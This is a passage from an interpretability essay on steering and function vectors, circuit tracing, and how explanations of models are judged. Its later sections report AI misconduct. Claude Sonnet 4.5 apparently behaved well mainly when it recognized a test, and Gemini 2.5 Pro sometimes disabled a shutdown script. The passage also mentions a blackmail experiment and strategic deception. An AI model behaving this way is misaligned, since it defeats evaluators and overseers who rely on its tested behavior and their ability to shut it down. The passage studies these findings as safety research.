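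They leave several parts of the behavior unexplained, including how the model estimates the width from lines of different lengths and how it handles words that span several tokens.

### What reads a steering vector

Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) applied the same approach to an artificial change in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, tracing refusal vectors through three open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They compared each model's activations with and without steering and ranked the connections between components by how much of the change in output each carried. Between 8 and 11 percent of the connections after the steering layer were enough to recover 85 percent of the effect.

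They then trained two more refusal vectors instead of computing them by difference of means. The three vectors pointed in fairly different directions (cosines of 0.10 to 0.42), but they worked through nearly the same circuit. A circuit found for one vector also carried the effect of the others, while random circuits twice the size recovered less than a tenth of that effect. This is better evidence of a shared mechanism than behavior alone.

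An attention head computes attention scores that determine which tokens it reads, and it applies a fixed matrix to what it reads to produce what it writes. To see how the vector acts, Cheng and colleagues blocked its effect on different parts and measured the loss in steering success.

| What they blocked | Average loss (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| All changes to attention scores | 8.8 |
| All changes to what the heads read | 64.0 |
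| The vector's direct effect on what the heads read | 47.0 |
| The vector's direct effect on the MLPs | 45.2 |

Steering toward or away from refusal therefore mostly changes what attention heads output, not which tokens they attend to. This also gave the researchers a new way to interpret the steering vector s. If O is a head's fixed matrix, steering adds a term proportional to Os to the head's output, so they projected Os to words instead of s.

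This made a large difference for two of the vectors. One of Gemma's vectors projected to fragments like "disambiguazione" and "httphttps". After passing through one head, it projected to "prohibition" and "forbidding", and after another, to "wouldn" and "don". Like the tuned lens's translation step, a head's matrix can move a signal from a direction that doesn't affect the output matrix's result to one that does.

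This is the most direct evidence so far that a vector whose own projection is meaningless can become intelligible once we know which components read it. But the researchers picked the displayed words from each head's top 20, and sometimes had to reverse the sign of the head's output first. A head can also write only in a limited range of directions, so the one that wrote "forbidding" for all three vectors might do so for many unrelated ones. Passing random vectors through it would test this. The MLPs account for a large part of the effect, and nobody has explained what they do with the vector.

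*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (Wessel, 2026) examines function vectors in a similar way. It uses a task in which a model sees triples of arbitrary words and has to complete a new one. The third word repeats the first under one rule and the second under the other. Earlier work had found a three-stage circuit for this task: heads that convert words into something like variables, heads that apply the rule to them, and heads that retrieve the right word.

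In Gemma 2-2B, adding a function vector for the first rule raised accuracy on prompts without examples from 1 to 86 percent. Removing the retrieval heads reduced this to 13 percent. Removing the rule-applying heads instead reduced it only to 65 percent, and for the second rule, removing them made no difference. The vector seems to largely replace the output of the rule-applying heads, while the retrieval heads find the word in the prompt.

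This explains how one vector can produce many different answers without containing any of them, and the same could be true of the capitals vector. But Wessel added the vector at 25 times its original size, and the task only requires copying a word. Removing the retrieval heads might have damaged copying in general, in which case the drop to 13 percent shows that the vector's effect depends on those heads, but not that the heads read the vector directly.

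Other studies show that much remains untraced. *Contextualize-then-Aggregate* (2025) describes the question of how a model assembles function vectors from the examples in a prompt as largely open. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) follows a direction that acts partly through the queries of certain heads, which help determine where those heads attend. These queries carry a quarter to a third of the direction's effect, or about half in one run. The rest may pass through the same heads in a way the experiment can't detect, or through many other heads that each read the direction weakly.

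Components can also cancel each other. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) examines three Pythia models and separates heads that support the right answer from heads that oppose it. Removing the opposing heads improved accuracy in all six settings. A small total effect can therefore be the sum of large opposing contributions, and a search based only on totals may miss the components that matter most.

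### Attribution graphs and what they leave over

Tracing every connection by hand is slow. *Circuit Tracing*, a 2025 Anthropic paper, introduced a way to draw the computation behind one output as a graph:

1. Train a substitute for the model's MLPs that builds their outputs from a small number of active features, most of which people can hopefully interpret.
2. Run the model on a prompt and record the difference between the real and substitute outputs at each layer. Add this error back, so that the result is exactly the model's own.
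3. Hold the attention scores and rescaling factors fixed, which makes the effect of each feature on the next one linear.
4. Draw the features, input tokens, errors and output as nodes, and connect them by the size of these effects. Then remove the nodes and connections that hardly affect the output.

The graph always accounts for the output, because the error nodes supply whatever the features miss. Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* describes the same correction. Without this correction, the substitute model matches the original model's output in only about half of cases. The normalized reconstruction error was 11.5 percent in an 18-layer model and 21.7 percent in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

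These percentages don't measure how much of the computation is missing, because a signal with little variance can control the answer, as with the negation switch. Errors also accumulate along a path. If a fifth of the input at each step comes from error nodes, only about half (0.8³) of the influence along a three-step path comes entirely from features.

Some of the error may shrink with better tools. Engels and colleagues could predict about half of sparse autoencoders' error linearly from the activation, according to a comment on *What is the functional role of SAE errors*. They suspect that this half contains features the autoencoder hasn't learned yet and that the other half comes from the autoencoder itself.

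A graph that holds the attention scores fixed also can't show how those scores are computed, which matters more for some behaviors than others. Refusal steering still mostly works with fixed scores, so a graph could show much of how it takes effect. But the boundary heads compare the count with the line width in the attention scores themselves. A graph for the "aluminum" prompt showed that features for both led to a line break, but the researchers had to analyze attention separately to find the rotation.

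### When several accounts fit

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* tested whether a complete search would find a single explanation. It trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three units, to compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. It then listed every possible circuit in the network. Of these, 85 did the task perfectly by themselves, with an average of 536 interpretations per circuit as a sequence of logic gates.

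They also tried starting from an algorithm. "One or the other, but not both" and "the first without the second, or the second without the first" are different ways to compute the same function. Both passed the interchange test perfectly in this network, with 159 successful mappings in total. The maps assigned simple yes-or-no variables to groups of units, so this ambiguity doesn't depend on the elaborate maps in the triviality theorem. With five units per layer instead of two, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the count, but more than one remained.

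The circuit counts somewhat overstate the problem, because circuits were tested only on whether they could do the task alone. Wang and colleagues' completeness test would reject a circuit that left out a backup route. The 159 mappings are harder to dismiss, since each had already passed a demanding causal test.

Self-repair causes similar trouble in large models. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues removed layers from a 7-billion-parameter model while it recalled facts. Other layers typically restored about 70 percent of the original output, so a part may contribute most of the output in ordinary runs even if removing it has little effect. Wang and colleagues had suspected that backup heads result from dropout, a training method that switches off random units, but this model's developers hadn't used it.

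Philosophers speak of multiple realization when different physical arrangements can perform the same function. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* reports something similar, with different units filling the same role in different models. Explanation is still possible, but this finding suggests describing a mechanism by its roles and treating the list of heads as specific to one model.

Even when researchers correctly locate a mechanism, its location may be a poor guide to controlling the model. In causal tracing, researchers add noise to the name of a subject, such as the Eiffel Tower, and then restore the original activations one place at a time to see which restorations bring back the right answer. The method pointed to MLPs in the middle layers, and its developers edited facts there. But *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) found that tracing results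 gave no useful information about which layer was best to edit when replacing one fact with another. Edits often worked in layers where tracing had found little.

An edit can change a model's answer at a layer that doesn't store the fact, because layers add their outputs to the residual stream. If layer 6 adds 3 to the score for "Paris", an edit that makes layer 10 add 5 to the score for "Rome" will change the answer, even though layer 10 never stored the fact. A successful edit therefore doesn't show where the model stores a fact, and an account of how the model normally recalls the fact can be correct even if it doesn't predict which edit works best.

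### Choosing between accounts

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue that, besides matching behavior, an explanation should be about the network itself, refer to real things inside it, give an unbroken causal chain and make testable predictions. They distinguish behavioral faithfulness, where an explanation gives the same outputs as the model, from explanatory faithfulness, where its intermediate steps also match.

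The distinction is useful. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* presents evidence that circuits from models trained to have very few connections are easy to read but may not match what those models compute. But explanatory faithfulness can't settle every case. In the "exclusive or" network, for example, the intermediate steps of both algorithms have matching states.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi's *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) addresses what to prefer when several accounts fit. It collects "explanatory virtues" from the philosophy of science, which are properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. Besides accuracy, they include simplicity, success with new data, and the ability to explain several observations together. An explanation should also be hard to vary, meaning that no small change to it improves

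log(accuracy) − complexity.

Suppose we score an account by its log accuracy minus its complexity, both in bits. An account with a log accuracy of −2 and a complexity of 10 scores −12. Adding a special exception raises the log accuracy to −1 but also raises the complexity to 14. The score falls to −15, so we should reject the exception.

By these criteria, the account of character counting is better than a bare steering result, because it correctly predicted the effect of "@@" and because one mechanism covers many line widths. The criteria don't distinguish between the two algorithms for "exclusive or", which are about equally simple and give the same answers. The formula also requires a measure of complexity, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that interpretability has no agreed measure. They judge existing circuit research to be weak at unification, since researchers usually study one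 behavior at a time and seldom connect the results.

They think highly of compact proofs, which turn an explanation of a model into a formal guarantee about its accuracy. A better explanation allows a tighter guarantee or a shorter proof. This would give researchers a strict way to compare explanations, but nobody yet knows how to get useful guarantees for much larger models.

In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, Kästner and Crook (2024) argue that researchers should try to explain how a whole system is organized, because safety depends on how the system will behave in new situations. Their example is CLIP, an image model that classified an apple as a phone when someone stuck a label reading "phone" on it. Ordinary testing hadn't predicted this error, but it made sense once researchers found units in the model that respond to both pictures and written words.

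That is a good argument for studying mechanisms, but completeness for a whole model seems out of reach with current methods, since researchers can't test every subset of even 26 heads. Completeness for a particular question is more realistic, and it comes in degrees. Ayonrinde and Jaburi likewise argue that we can interpret a network only at a chosen level of precision, and that the right level depends on the explanation's purpose. A circuit that carries 85 percent of a steering effect may be enough to improve the vector but not to rule out rare failures.

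The question being asked also determines what counts as missing from an explanation, as Craver and Kaplan argued about relevant detail. Wang and colleagues' circuit explains fairly well why GPT-2 writes "Mary" and not "John". It explains much less about why the model writes a name at all, because the three-name prompts also call for a name, so averaging over them leaves that part of the computation in place.

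## What an unreadable control direction could be

Nadaf looked for capitals in every test of the capitals vector. The word projection counted correct answers among the vector's top tokens, and the lenses and the probe tried to recover the right answer from the model's activations. None of these tests looked for the task itself. At least four hypotheses about the vector therefore remain open, and more than one of them could be true:

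- **Command:** the direction sets what later layers do. It has content, but the content is an instruction and not an answer.
- **Hidden description:** the direction represents some fact, in a form that no decoder tried so far can read.
- **Artificial push:** the direction changes the output by a route the model doesn't normally use, and has no content.
- **Partial cause:** the direction is one part of a cause that lies in several places, and a decoder would need all the parts to read anything.

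### Can a command be content?

In *Intention* (1957), the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe imagines a man who shops from a list while a detective writes down everything he buys. The two lists could contain the same words. But if butter is on both lists and the man comes home with margarine, he made a mistake in shopping, while the detective made a mistake in writing the list.

The detective's list has descriptive content, and the shopper's has directive content. In *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* (1995), Ruth Millikan explains the difference by what a representation does for its users. A descriptive representation must match the world for its users to succeed in the normal way, while a directive one has the function of guiding its users to make the world match it. Some representations do both, such as a honeybee's dance, which maps where the nectar is and sends other bees there. Shea also recognizes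 directive content and ties it to the conditions that a state has the function of bringing about.

Williams and colleagues point to a similar distinction between believing that a house is on fire and intending to set it on fire. They think researchers have paid too little attention to whether AI systems have anything like this distinction.

The negation switch *s* in the two-number network resembles the bee's dance in being both a description and a command. It equals 1 when a prompt requests an opposite, and that value makes the next layer reverse *a*. A probe would show that *s* encodes the request, and an intervention on *s* would show that it controls the reversal.

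Williams and colleagues define content as a condition outside the system, so "compute the antonym" doesn't qualify if it describes an internal operation. But we can restate the command as "the next word is the antonym of the word in the prompt". The model can fail to fulfill this, for example by answering "hot" with "warm", so error is possible.

We also need a reason to call the vector a command and not just a cause. A blown fuse turns off the lights, but it isn't a command to turn them off. A thermostat's dial setting is more like a command, because different settings produce different target temperatures and engineers built the heating system to respond to them. Function vectors are similar in that different vectors produce different tasks. Training could play the engineers' role, since a model predicts text better if it picks up a pattern from earlier examples and continues it. Later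 layers have plausibly learned to respond to states that mark the pattern, so it seems reasonable to say that these states have directive content. A steering vector has the same content only if it acts on the same later components in the same way, which is less likely at several times its natural size.

### Tests that could separate the hypotheses

A researcher can test whether a vector acts as a command or a description by using prompts where the two would have different effects. Suppose we add the capitals vector to "The currency of Japan is". If the vector is a command to name the capital, it should push the model toward "Tokyo". A description such as "this prompt is about capitals" should have more effect when we ask the model what kind of question it has received. Gurnee and colleagues saw a similar difference when they swapped "Spanish" for "French", which changed the model's answers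 about a passage's language but not the language in which it continued the passage.

The best evidence for a hidden description would be a new decoder that reads it. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025) proposes training an AI assistant to predict a model's behavior from its activations. One part compresses the activations into a short list of concepts that people can inspect, and a second part answers questions using only that list. If such an assistant could predict from the vector what the steered model would do on new prompts, we would have good reason to think it was reading a description there. A failure would be weaker evidence, since a different decoder might still succeed. Joshi and colleagues compare the situation to two iron filings, one of them magnetized, which look and weigh the same but respond differently to a magnet.

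If the vector is only an artificial push, its effect should depend on conditions that don't occur in ordinary runs. To test this, researchers can apply the vector at the size it has in ordinary runs, and remove its direction from runs in which worked examples already make the model succeed. They can also trace whether the vector and the examples act through the same components. The illusion that Makelov and colleagues described shows why successful steering can't replace these tests.

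A partial cause should interact with the other parts. Let y be the output, and compare four runs:

interaction = y(vector and input) − y(vector only) − y(input only) + y(neither).

In the two-number network, the state starts at (0, −1), where y = 0, and the input raises a to 2, which makes y = 2. Adding the switch vector (0, 2) gives y = −2 with the input and 0 without it, so the interaction is −4. Adding (−4, 0), which pushes directly toward "cold", gives −2 with the input and −4 without it, so the interaction is 0. A large interaction shows that the vector's effect depends on the input. To show that the *content* is also divided between them, a researcher would need a decoder that succeeds on the two together and fails on each alone.

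### What the capitals vector adds to the prompt

Nadaf computed a separate vector for each of eight wordings. The table gives the results in the base Llama model when the vector and the test used the same wording.

| Wording | Capitals named with steering (%) |
|---|---|
| The capital of {country} is | 86 |
| {country}'s capital city is | 22 |
| capital({country}) = | 34 |
| country_capital: {country} → | 88 |
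| What is the capital of {country}? | 58 |
| Which city is the capital of {country}? | 76 |
| Capital city identification: {country} has capital | 84 |
| For the country {country}, the capital is | 84 |

All eight contain the word "capital", and so do both sets of prompts used to compute each vector, those with worked examples and those without. The subtraction may therefore remove the task. Suppose one number in the activation marks that the prompt is about capitals and another marks that the answer should come immediately. If the state is (1, 1) with examples and (1, 0) without them, the difference is (0, 1), which contains nothing about capitals.

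The model's scores also fit this possibility. Without steering, it named 8 percent of capitals from a bare prompt and 84 percent after five examples. It must encode most of them, and the bare prompt already supplies the country and the word "capital". The examples may mainly add a cue to give the answer at once, instead of continuing with something like "a city on the Seine". A vector that carried only this cue would also raise the score.

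Nadaf concludes that function vectors encode "computational instructions", partly because the vectors project to fragments, work best in early layers and transfer between wordings. This is good evidence that they are not answers, but it doesn't show which instruction the capitals vector carries. Transfer can't settle this because every wording names the task, and Nadaf's patching experiments also stayed within one task. Testing the vector on the currency prompt would be more informative. The output "Tokyo" would favor a command to name the capital, and "yen" would favor a command to answer at once.

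Other function vectors give mixed evidence. In Shih and colleagues' Qwen experiment, a vector from a different task worked at least as well as the vector for the correct task, which suggests a general push to answer, but that result didn't hold in Llama. There is better evidence that Todd and colleagues' French vector encodes its task, since it worked in prompts with no examples and no request to translate. Nadaf's first-letter vectors projected mostly to single characters, so they seem to encode at least the kind of answer required.

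A hidden description of the task remains possible mainly because nobody has tested for one. Nadaf trained the nonlinear probe on unsteered activations, so its training data did not include whatever the vector adds. The other decoders were used to look for answers, so they could have missed a description of the task.

The vector could also be an artificial push, even though it comes from ordinary activations. Nadaf reported only the best result across several strengths and didn't remove the direction from runs with examples. The alignment between two wordings' vectors also had almost no correlation with how well one vector worked on the other wording's prompts (0.05 for capitals in base Llama). We would expect this if many different pushes could start the same process, but some wordings produced weak vectors, which could hide a relationship.

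The vector must be only a partial cause of the answer, because it produces Paris or Cairo depending on the country in the prompt. No decoder could find the capital in the vector alone. We could also use the currency prompt to test whether the task is split between the vector and the word "capital". For now, the simplest account that fits the results is that the vector acts as a command to answer directly, while the prompt supplies the task and the country.

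### Control without an explanation

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) explains why the company's interpretability team stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. The team now chooses a problem that matters for safety, finds a measurable proxy task for it, and tries the simplest methods first. According to the interviewer Robert Wiblin, Nanda no longer sees a path to a deep and reliable understanding of what AI systems are thinking.

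The team's main example is an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Before releasing the model, Anthropic measured a 0 percent rate of misaligned behavior in its usual tests. But the model had become much better at recognizing tests and behaving well in them. When the researchers subtracted a steering vector for awareness of being tested, the rate rose to about 8 percent. The vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did not perform better.

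Google DeepMind classifies this as control, not understanding. When the goal is understanding, the team wants that understanding to lead to a prediction that could fail. In one investigation, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was going to shut it down. The researchers read the model's written reasoning, without needing its activations, and guessed that it was confused about whether to finish its math problems or allow the shutdown. When they added to the prompt that shutdown took priority, it always complied.

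A pragmatist checks whether a vector will work on new inputs by testing it on more of them, and being able to read the vector does not replace that testing. The team had expected probes built from a few interpretable features to hold up better than ordinary probes on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. Nadaf also concludes that only behavioral testing can validate a vector. However, the eight wordings were not designed to defeat the vector, while someone trying to get around a safeguard can keep rephrasing a request.

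The audit's result is harder to interpret. Subtracting the vector may have revealed what Sonnet 4.5 does when it doesn't suspect a test, or it may have caused misbehavior directly because the vector also contains something related to misbehavior. Google DeepMind raises the second possibility but doubts that it explains the result. A researcher could check by subtracting the vector in situations that the model doesn't take for tests. If misbehavior becomes more frequent there, the subtraction is probably causing some of it, while an unchanged rate would mean that it is probably revealing what the model already does.

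Reading the vector would not settle this. In Gurnee and colleagues' blackmail experiment, the lens vectors for "fake" and "fictional" were readable, but Nanda doubted that removing them had stopped the model from recognizing the test.

### The case for understanding first

*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025) compares using unexplained methods to fixing software by changing settings until it works. The fix may last, but the programmer doesn't know what would break it. Gao expects researchers who know why a method works to be more likely to have one that keeps working, or at least to get some warning before it fails. The "@@" experiment supports this, because the researchers got the idea for it from the mechanism that counts characters.

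A steering vector alone doesn't meet Ayonrinde and Jaburi's requirement of an unbroken causal chain, so by their standard it offers a way to control a model without explaining it. Google DeepMind says much the same about its own example. The two sides mostly agree about what a vector is, but they disagree about how often we need an explanation.

Some critics think the pragmatic approach will make researchers less likely to find explanations. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects to keeping interpretability tools while judging them by a chosen downstream metric. Google DeepMind accepts that metrics can mislead. For example, a lie detector that picks up only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", could get a perfect score on a test and still miss strategic deception. Another critic, in a comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, argues that Newton and Darwin could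 not have predicted how their theories would change the world, and that researchers who ask for useful results within ten years will miss discoveries like theirs. That may be a good reason to fund open-ended research, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether to use a particular vector today.

The ambitious approach can't yet provide the assurance its proponents want either. Gao writes that every existing method scores zero on the strictest measures. In reply, one commenter argues that answering a question about a model with certainty requires ruling out hidden structure anywhere in it, and that self-repair makes even approximate assurance difficult. If Anthropic had refused to steer until it had a full explanation, the auditors would have had only the 0 percent figure, which was probably more misleading than the 8 percent figure.

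### Three levels of causal claim

Joshi and colleagues take a pluralist position, on which the evidence a researcher needs depends on the claim. They sort claims with three levels of causal question from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. For an activation h and an outcome y, such as refusing a request, the levels are:

- **Association:** does h predict refusal? It does if p(y | h) differs from p(y).
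- **Intervention:** does changing h change how often the model refuses? Here the researcher compares p(y | do(h = h′)) with p(y), where "do" means setting h to h′ instead of waiting for it to take that value.
- **Counterfactual:** on this particular prompt, where the model complied, would it have refused if h had been h′?

Evidence at one level generally doesn't establish a claim at a higher level. For example, flipping the negation switch can leave the average output unchanged while reversing the answer on every prompt.

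Joshi and colleagues call counterfactual claims "largely unverifiable" without controlled supervision, which seems too pessimistic for claims about a specific activation. Researchers can run a network again on the same prompt with one activation changed, as long as they control any randomness in how it picks words, whereas doctors can't give a patient a drug and also see what would have happened without it. The warning applies better to claims about concepts. To find out whether a model would have refused if it had recognized a request as harmful, we need to know which edit amounts to that recognition.

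They apply the same idea to probing and steering. Reading honesty along a direction with a probe, or changing behavior by steering along it, isn't enough to show that the model *represents* honesty there. Researchers should also show that the steering effect transfers to other kinds of input, is specific to honesty, and combines as expected with the rest of the computation.

In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that the wording of about half could suggest more than the method had established, often through verbs such as "encodes". They attribute this to the field's unsettled terminology and don't conclude that the findings are unreliable.

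Different purposes also require different amounts of detail. A classifier only needs the categories to stay separable. Joshi and colleagues suggest that steering needs the right group of dimensions, and that editing a single piece of knowledge needs its individual components. Williams and colleagues doubt that a network has one correct division into parts, because the best division for controlling its outputs may not be the best for detecting deception.

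### Trusting the vector on new inputs and in audits

A pluralist can still reject a method that works. Joshi and colleagues argue against the pragmatists that success on a stand-in task justifies trust elsewhere only if it rules out explanations that predict success on that task but failure on the real one. Two readings of the capitals vector, "name the capital" and "answer at once", both predict success on all eight wordings, but they predict different results on the currency prompt. We would learn more about the vector's effect on new inputs by trying that prompt than by testing another fifty countries.

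We can rely on an unreadable direction, with some caution, for inputs on which the surviving hypotheses make the same prediction. For the capitals vector, those are probably short prompts that name both the country and the task. Where their predictions differ, past success is weak evidence that the vector will work, and researchers have to test it on those inputs or learn more about its mechanism.

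In an audit, an unreadable direction is most useful for finding problems that auditors can then confirm without it. If a steered model misbehaves, they can look for an ordinary prompt that produces the same behavior. Until they find one, they can claim only that the *steered* model misbehaves about 8 percent of the time. Good behavior under steering would be harder to interpret, because the vector may have failed to stop the model from recognizing the test. Auditors would need to measure separately whether the model recognized it.
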